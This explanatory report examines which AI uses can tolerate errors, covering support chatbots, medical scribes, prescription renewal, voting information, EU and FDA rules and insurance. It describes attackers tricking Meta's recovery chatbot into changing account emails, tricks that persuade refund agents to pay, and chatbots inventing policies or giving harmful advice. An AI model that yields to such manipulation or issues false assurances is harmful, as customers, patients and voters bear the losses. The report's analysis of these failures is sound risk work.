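Some companies also let an AI agent pay refunds itself. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in the simulated airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues. If an airline's agent handled 10,000 conversations in a day and gave a $2,000 refund in each, the airline would lose $20 million. That is extremely unlikely, but losses could move toward that figure if a trick for persuading the agent to give refunds spread online.

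Capping each refund at $100 would still leave a worst case of $1 million a day. A daily limit of $5,000 on all automatic refunds helps far more, because the maximum daily loss no longer depends on the number of refunds. With only the daily limit in place, the false rule in the example would lead the agent to pay seven refunds of $650 before an eighth exceeded the limit. If staff investigated and found the false rule that day, the loss would be $4,550 instead of $2.9 million. Even if nobody investigated for 89 days, the loss could not exceed $445,000.

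The drawback is that some customers with genuine claims have to wait for a person once the agent reaches the limit. The airline's payment software, not the agent, also has to enforce the limit.

A cap limits only what the agent pays, though, and a company may also have to keep the agent's promises. Air Canada's chatbot paid Moffatt nothing, but the airline still owed him money because of what the chatbot had told him. To limit such promises, a company could have the chatbot show customers the approved text of a policy instead of writing its own version.

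### Access to accounts

Support staff can often reset passwords and change the email address on an account. An AI system with the same powers can do much more harm than one that only answers questions.

In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, an average of about 460 a day over those 44 days. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure.

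Accounts of the cause differ too. Android Authority reports that attackers tricked the chatbot into changing the email addresses used for account recovery. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a vulnerability in the AI-assisted system. But according to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked*, Meta also said that the recovery tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate piece of code.

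If Meta is right, a more accurate model would not have prevented the breach. Either way, the tool could give someone control of an account without reliably checking that it was theirs. Ordinary software can make that check before any reset. Meta made the affected users reset their passwords and log in again. That returns an account to its owner, but it can't undo what an attacker has already read.

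### When the stakes are in the question

A company can see from a list of permissions that a chatbot can reset passwords, but high stakes are harder to notice when the chatbot only answers questions.

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered to help prevent eating disorders. In 2023 NEDA closed its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA had told the helpline's volunteers that it would move towards Tessa, though it later said closing the helpline and moving towards Tessa were separate decisions.

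Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried Tessa that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the chatbot told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Diet programmes give many people the same advice, and a reviewer checking only the facts might well mark it correct. But the severity of the error depended on who was asking, because for someone with an eating disorder, a focus on losing weight can feed the illness, which can be fatal.

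Tessa's designers had understood this and given it only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran it, then added a feature that generated new replies. Cass says its contract with NEDA covered the change, while NEDA says nobody told it. The researchers had tested the scripted version, so their results were hardly evidence about the new one, though both were called Tessa.

NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Seven months earlier, it had forwarded a complaint about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks. Cass says that advice was part of the script, but the psychologist who helped lead the original design denies this. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, and nobody has established how many patients received such advice or whether it made any of them worse.

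New York City's chatbot for business owners, which the city launched in October 2023 to explain its rules, gave bad advice much more often. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Employers may not take workers' tips, and landlords may turn away tenants with vouchers only in rare circumstances.

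Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt, the person who stood to lose money, and he had a screenshot to prove it. When a chatbot misleads an employer, the workers lose the money and may never learn that a chatbot was involved, so the error is less likely to be discovered and harder to correct.

Shortly before the errors became public, the head of the city's small business department mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, adding that the city could not lose people's trust "even one time". By that standard, the use could tolerate almost no serious errors, yet the chatbot failed on basic questions. The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

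### Voting questions

Questions about when and how to vote are as simple as questions about shop hours, but a voter can't get a missed election back. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe tests of seven AI services before the November 2026 American midterm elections. The testers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

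About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner also report that the services refused or otherwise failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but the voter still has to find the information elsewhere.

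Another test from that autumn, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found problems in 29 percent of answers to general questions in English. More than half of those answers were only incomplete or unclear. The rest, 12 percent of all answers, were outdated or inaccurate, which is close to the first test's 13.9 percent. ISD counts all of these as able to mislead voters, so its standard for a misleading answer seems looser than the first test's. In two answers, the model Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

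More people ask these questions as the time for correcting mistakes runs out. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, reports that about 0.51 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Suppose 100,000 people asked a chatbot about voting logistics that day, and 5.9 percent got a misleading answer. If a tenth of those relied on it, 590 people could lose their vote. A month earlier, many of them would have had time to notice the mistake.

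These figures don't show that chatbots leave voters worse informed, because people who don't ask a chatbot may rely on a friend or an old web page. But voting dates and deadlines are published facts, so a chatbot can look them up instead of composing an answer. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude would draw on a database from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the answers in the October test may predate the change.

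### What companies kept and what they reversed

Cursor kept using AI for first replies to support emails, but began labelling them as AI-generated and refunded the user who had complained, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. This response seems proportionate. The labels give customers a reason to question a strange answer, though they don't make false answers rarer.

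Meta paused its account recovery tool but kept its wider plans for AI. It promised to fix the identity check before relaunching the tool and to review similar ones, according to TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*.

New York kept its chatbot online for about 22 months after journalists documented its errors. Officials expected it to improve, as online maps had. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" while looking for budget savings, and that the city had removed it by 4 February 2026. A member of his transition team had brought him the journalists' findings.

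The payments company Klarna is often cited as having reversed its move to AI customer service. The head of a security company told Goldman that in February 2025 Klarna went back on replacing all its human agents, after complaints about false answers from its chatbot. He does not work for Klarna, so his account is weak evidence about its reasons.

Complaints, press reports and a security breach prompted most of these decisions. None of the organisations seems to have published a comparison of how often its AI and its human staff made serious errors. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether automated support is worse than human support on average, but they show which errors an operator could repair.

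### Which support tasks can tolerate errors?

| Task | Worst plausible error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a parcel | A wasted trip | Yes, with an apology or a small credit |
| Explaining a refund rule | A false promise to every customer who asks | Yes, if the company keeps the promise |
| Paying refunds under a daily limit | The whole limit lost each day | The company can absorb it |
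| Resetting passwords | Strangers take over thousands of accounts | Owners can recover the accounts, but not their privacy |
| Explaining the law to employers or landlords | Workers lose pay, or tenants lose a home | Partly, if they find out |
| Giving voting dates | People lose their vote | Not after the polls close |
| Giving diet advice to someone with an eating disorder | A relapse, possibly death | Often not |

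The first three tasks can tolerate fairly frequent errors, as long as someone checks the rules regularly and the limit is low enough. The other four need a safeguard outside the model, such as an identity check, an official database or a trained person.

One chat window may receive all of these questions, and people confide in support chatbots as they do in companions. Someone cancelling a gym membership may mention an eating disorder. A company can train a filter to pass such messages to a person, but if 50 arrive each day and the filter misses 1 in 100, the chatbot will answer one of them every two days on average. Banning the chatbot from resetting passwords is more dependable, because ordinary software can enforce the ban whatever the customer types.

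## Which medical uses can tolerate rare errors?

Clinics and patients use AI for medical jobs with very different stakes, although Shazeer treated medicine as a single high-stakes use when he compared AI friends with AI doctors. For example, most people who message a clinic want to move an appointment or ask for a form, but one of them may mention chest pain.

| Use | Worst plausible error | Can anyone undo it? | Who checks? |
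|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | An urgent patient waits for weeks | Usually, if somebody notices in time | Reception staff and the patient |
| Note-taking | A false drug, dose or allergy enters the record | Yes, until somebody acts on it | The clinician who saw the patient |
| Advice to clinicians | A clinician overlooks a dangerous illness | Often, before treatment starts | The clinician |
| Advice to patients | A seriously ill person stays at home | Often not | Only the patient |
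| Renewing prescriptions without a clinician | A harmful drug continues for up to 90 days | A doctor can stop the drug, but the injury may be permanent | A pharmacist |

Any of the five uses can contribute to a death, so severity alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ more in how many people could notice an error before it harms the patient, and in whether those people have the information to do so.

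Scheduling is probably the most tolerant medical use, provided the system only picks times and doesn't decide who can wait. But a wrong rule can still do serious harm if it runs for long enough. In May 2018 England's health secretary told Parliament that a computer fault dating from 2009 had left about 450,000 women without an invitation to their last breast screening, and might have shortened up to 270 lives. Officials soon cut the estimates to 174,000 women and fewer than 75 lives. The system didn't use AI, but a fault in an AI scheduler could also go unnoticed, since few people complain about missing a letter they didn't know they were due.

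### Note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, lists this among the benefits AI can already deliver when done well. The next clinician may choose a drug based on the note, so an invented sentence can do as much harm as bad advice, even though drafting notes looks like clerical work.

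Much of the early worry about such inventions concerned Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 recorded clips. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or false associations, so roughly one clip in 260 had a harmful invention in its transcript.

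The clips came from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses. A patient who speaks haltingly would therefore be more likely than average to get a false record, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this. In a later test by Barański and colleagues, one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech.

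Faults like these can spread, because developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla that erased the original recordings for data safety. A clinician who later doubted a sentence in a transcript could not check it against the recording.

Newer scribes use a language model to turn the transcript into a note, and the model can add errors of its own. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports that clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 such notes and found that the model had made up 1.47 percent of them. Of these inventions, 44 percent were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. That is nearly one major invention for every five notes.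 The average covers many experimental versions, though, and better prompts brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in California to one of two commercial scribes or to none. The doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred occasionally, and the trial recorded one mild patient safety event. These results are reassuring about everyday use, but doctors can only report the inaccuracies they notice.

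Human review removed about seven eighths of the clinically significant errors in older speech-recognition notes. If one AI note in 100 initially contained a major fabrication and clinicians removed the same share, about one signed note in 800 would still contain one. That rate is probably tolerable for the history of a sore knee, because the next clinician will usually ask again. It is too high for allergies and doses, which a clinic can copy from its prescribing software instead of from the conversation.

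### Advice to clinicians

Hospitals used software to advise clinicians long before language models, and one of these tools shows that a developer's accuracy figure may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the first higher 76 to 83 percent of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a figure of 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

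At the alert threshold the hospital used, Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Epic later overhauled the model. This use tolerated errors better than you might expect from the miss rate, because patients whose sepsis the model missed still got the care they would have had without it. That held only if nurses and doctors didn't take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was safe.

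*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) is the largest study of a language model giving advice during real visits. It covered 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, and compared visits to clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with visits to clinicians who didn't. The tool ran GPT-4o in the background and checked what the clinician had written. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a warning the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. The clinician always made the final decision.

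A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Those with it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in one visit out of 18.1, so the rate without it must have been about

1 / (18.1 × 0.16) ≈ 35 percent.

The same calculation for treatment gives about 57 percent. These are very high baselines for human error. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The panel also counted every clinically meaningful error, and most of these were presumably far from catastrophic.

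The evidence on patients' health is weaker. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Staff reported no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. But the AI group had about 20,600 visits, so by the rule of three the true rate of such harm could be as high as 1 in 6,900, or 58 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. That assumes staff would notice and report every case. Several members of the research team work for Penda or OpenAI.

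An earlier trial of a much narrower tool did measure deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues studied 15,965 patients in Taiwan. An AI system read their heart tracings, and in a randomly chosen group it warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of that group died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That would be about one fewer death per 140 patients, though the true effect could be close to zero.

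### Mostly errors of omission

The best source on the severity of bad advice is the NOHARM benchmark, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025). It is based on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm a patient might suffer if a doctor took or omitted each one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

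Following the advice of the 24 main AI systems exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. Tools that search medical literature and guidelines before answering did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test.

An incomplete answer usually does less harm when a doctor asks for a second opinion than when a patient without a doctor asks, because that patient has nobody to supply a test the answer left out.

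The NOHARM figures may be somewhat too high. The strict automatic grader often counted a step as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. But every model did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have mattered. The benchmark is also too small to detect rare failures. A system that made no severe error in 100 cases could still make one in up to 3 percent of cases.

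In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but lower than many models did alone, because they often left out the model's good recommendations. Including all of these would have raised their scores above the model's. Physicians in other experiments followed wrong advice too readily, so simply raising or lowering their trust in AI can't be the remedy.

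Some omissions come from what a hospital asks a model to do. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lump in the lung and a second, more urgent finding, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing the lung. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they nearly always included the urgent one. When Shin instead asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8 percent of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

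The scenarios were short texts built from templates, and better models exist now. But the result suggests that a hospital could test a lung-lump tool only on lung lumps, measure excellent accuracy, and never learn what the tool leaves out. Adding a second model may be a simple fix. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a second model with an open-ended instruction to look for anything missing recovered every omitted finding.

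People have the same weakness. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching chest scans for lumps failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla.

### Advice to patients

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to decide what to mention and how to interpret the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full description. People who used the same models for help did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgot to mention, but testing a model alone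 would not show this.

Rare cases can be bizarre as well as severe. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. Few testers of medical advice would have thought to ask about salt substitutes.

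Doctronic already offers such advice on a large scale through a free medical chatbot. Its proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reports more than 14 million chats and tens of thousands of users a day. The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time and the AI invented no clinical facts. The plans differed in the other four visits, and the percentage doesn't show how dangerous those differences were.

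By the rule of three, even if 500 visits contain no invented facts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. At 20,000 users a day, that would be up to 120 people a day. The service is anonymous by default, which protects users' privacy but makes errors harder to reverse, because the company may have no way to contact someone it gave bad advice. Users can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor, but they have to realise they need one.

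### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. The safeguards are mostly limits on what the system can do. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine, and the system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy, which can see that an AI system issued it. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

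The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid. It covers about 190 medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company left out all injections. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 after they have gone through. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check on one case in ten. After that, the system works alone, apart from random checks and the cases it passes on.

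In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the renewals. According to the state's presentation, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

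A later count is more informative about severe errors than the average agreement rate. Journalists obtained data, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, on 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, and in 13 cases both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on safety grounds. That is one in 178 if doctors reviewed every request, or more than one in 46 if they reviewed only the completed ones. Either rate would be alarming if the 13 renewals could have killed someone, but acceptable if the worst result was a wasted month on a weak dose. After about three months, the state's AI office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that disagreements up to then carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

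Doctronic reports no adverse events. But the AI completed only about 600 of the 2,317 prescription renewals, so even if somebody noticed every injury, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 200. If it had completed all 2,317, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 770.

The most worrying errors are probably those that nobody in the process can see. The list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and doctors need blood tests to use either drug safely. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can read laboratory results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI does ask whether patients have had their tests, but neither the patient nor the pharmacist may know that a result was abnormal.

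Utah could deal with this without a better model by allowing such renewals only when the system can read a recent result. So far it has removed one medicine from the list, and it plans stronger requirements on access to records. It has also exempted the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder for the next doctor to spot a mistake.

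Doctronic will also face pressure to let the AI approve more requests. The AI didn't approve 28 percent of requests, and doctors judged 31 percent of the clinical escalations among them too cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Since a wrong renewal does far more harm with some drugs than with others, the company should adjust the system separately for each drug.

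Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board also warned that patients who renew without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", as quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme when Perrone (2026) described it in July in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The state kept the pilot going but set up a joint working group with the board and brought in outside evaluators.

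In October Utah allowed another AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). One acne drug, isotretinoin, causes severe birth defects, so the harm an error could do depends more on which drugs the system may prescribe than on the condition it treats.

### Compared with what?

Clinicians make rare severe errors too. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. The licensing board's description of refills, in which a doctor reassesses the patient each time, is also closer to the ideal than to usual practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a covering clinician often approves renewals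 after only a limited look at test results or recent changes.

Some patients have no clinician at all. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient there who runs out of a heart drug may be harmed more by waiting than by an imperfect renewal. By NOHARM's comparison with doing nothing, banning a system that risks severe harm in 3 percent of cases would raise the risk to 37 percent if patients then got no advice.

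This is a strong argument against judging AI by its errors alone, but it supports some uses more than others. Doctors had found the NOHARM cases difficult enough to refer, so inaction was unusually dangerous in them. The right baseline also differs between patients. The same renewal system may be a great improvement for someone who lives three hours from a clinic but worse for someone whose doctor checks every blood test.

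### Fewer severe errors, but a new kind

Suppose clinicians in one state renew a million prescriptions a year and make 100 severe errors, all of them missed side effects or drug interactions. An AI system would make only 40 errors of that kind. But it would also renew 20 prescriptions for drugs that are damaging the patient's kidneys, because it can't see the blood tests that show the damage. The clinicians always check those tests. In total, the AI would make 60 severe errors instead of 100, so it looks clearly better.

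Whether the AI is better depends partly on how severe the new errors are. The AI prevents 60 errors of the old kind and adds 20 of the new kind, so it reduces total harm only if a new error does less than three times as much damage as an old one. If the old errors typically lead to a night in hospital and the new ones to a lifetime of dialysis, the clinicians are safer than the AI.

The comparison also depends on who would catch each kind of error. Pharmacists know about drug interactions but can't see the blood tests either. If they catch half of the old errors and none of the new ones, 50 of the clinicians' errors reach patients and 40 of the AI's do. If they catch 80 percent of the old errors and still none of the new ones, 20 of the clinicians' errors and 28 of the AI's reach patients, so the AI is worse. The two are equal when pharmacists catch two thirds of the old errors. Comparing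 the AI with clinicians without accounting for the pharmacist can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

Errors are also easier to tolerate when they are spread out, because a hospital can treat one new case of kidney failure every few weeks much more easily than 200 in one week after a faulty update.

The patients who gain are also different from those who lose. Patients who take drugs that can harm the kidneys were safe from this error before, and might reasonably object to a new risk so that other people have fewer drug interactions. The state can avoid this trade-off by sending renewals of those drugs to a doctor and letting the AI handle the rest, which would eliminate the 20 new errors and keep most of the benefit.

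That solution works only if someone knows about the new kind of error. Utah would need 150,000 renewals without a case to show with 95 percent confidence that the error happens in no more than 20 of every million renewals. At the pace of the state's first nine months, that would take about 49 years.

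## How do regulators and insurers sort AI uses by risk?

Showing that a severe error is rare can take decades, and regulators have to set rules for a product long before then. Most therefore sort AI systems by what the developer intends them to do. Insurers face the same uncertainty but also worry about how many of their customers a single fault could affect, which the regulators' categories mostly leave out.

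### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked). That is close to expected loss. Legislators weighed the risks when they wrote the Act, so to find out which rules apply, a company mostly has to look up its product's intended purpose in the Act and doesn't need to calculate probability or severity itself.

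*AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, describes the four levels of risk in the EU law. The law bans nine practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It allows high-risk systems but imposes many duties on the companies that make and use them. At the third level, companies mainly have to disclose that they use AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else is minimal risk and has almost no rules.

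The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is when the system is meant for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. These uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating people's credit and prioritising emergency calls.

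The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain four exemptions from the list. A system is exempt if it only

- does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improves work that a person has finished
- spots where decisions depart from an earlier pattern, such as a teacher's usual grading
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant law.

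None of these applies if the system profiles people. The provider (the company that develops the system) judges for itself whether the system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system.

Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. That seems sensible given how many errors reviewers miss. The Commission would also judge a group of linked agents as one system, so that a company can't split a risky job into harmless-looking parts.

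Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life and test it against thresholds they set in advance. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

These articles set no maximum failure rate like aviation's one failure per billion flight hours. The provider of System B, from the earlier example, could truthfully declare 99 percent accuracy, and a buyer would learn nothing from that figure about the system's daily $10 million error. The duty to manage risks is more useful here because it requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. In making that judgment, the provider comes close to choosing H, the acceptable harm, itself.

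### Which dates apply now

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that help companies comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

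| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including openness about chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for sorting job applications therefore has about another year to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time.

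### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a matrix in 2014 that sorts medical software into categories. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. Category IV software has the greatest potential effect on patients.

| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs care |
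|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain scans to decide how to treat an acute stroke is in category IV, while software that gives a doctor background information about strokes is in category II. The matrix therefore separates uses that a label such as "medical AI" would group together, but it doesn't include how often the software fails or how many patients it serves. It also rates software as less risky when a clinician makes the decision, which is correct only if the clinician notices bad advice.

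The FDA helped write the matrix but sorts all medical devices into three classes of its own. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most need no review before sale. For class II, manufacturers usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes devices such as pacemakers, which the FDA approves individually if the manufacturer provides enough evidence that they are safe and effective.

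These classes depend on how bad a hazard is and partly on whether regulators know how to control it. A faulty drug infusion pump can kill, but most of these pumps are in class II because the FDA believes specific requirements can keep them reasonably safe. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, the great majority by comparing them with an existing device. This is a practical way to review many products, but it doesn't measure one-in-a-million failures.

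A 2016 American statute excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients, who are less able to check the recommendations. But a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims usually falls outside the FDA's rules, even if many people ask it medical questions.

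Most classification schemes handle changes to AI products badly. The FDA has addressed this problem by letting a manufacturer submit a plan describing future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time.

### Why insurers fear shared failures

Many older liability policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes a company's general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. For policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

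Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its AI system causes a $1 million loss. The average cost is

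10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the failures are independent, $25 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99.99 percent of years. If all the companies use the same model and always fail together, average annual claims stay the same, but about once in 1,000 years the insurer faces a $10 billion bill, and $25 million would pay each client only $2,500.

A limit on each policy doesn't solve this, for the same reason that a cap on each refund didn't protect the airline. The insurer also needs a limit on its total losses from any one fault. It could insure clients that use different models, but Kim and colleagues' findings on shared errors suggest that this would help less than it appears to. Shared faults can spread quickly, as they have in ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers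 within hours.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a startup that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers cover for chatbots and other tools that do worse than expected. It told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that a policy might pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 percent.

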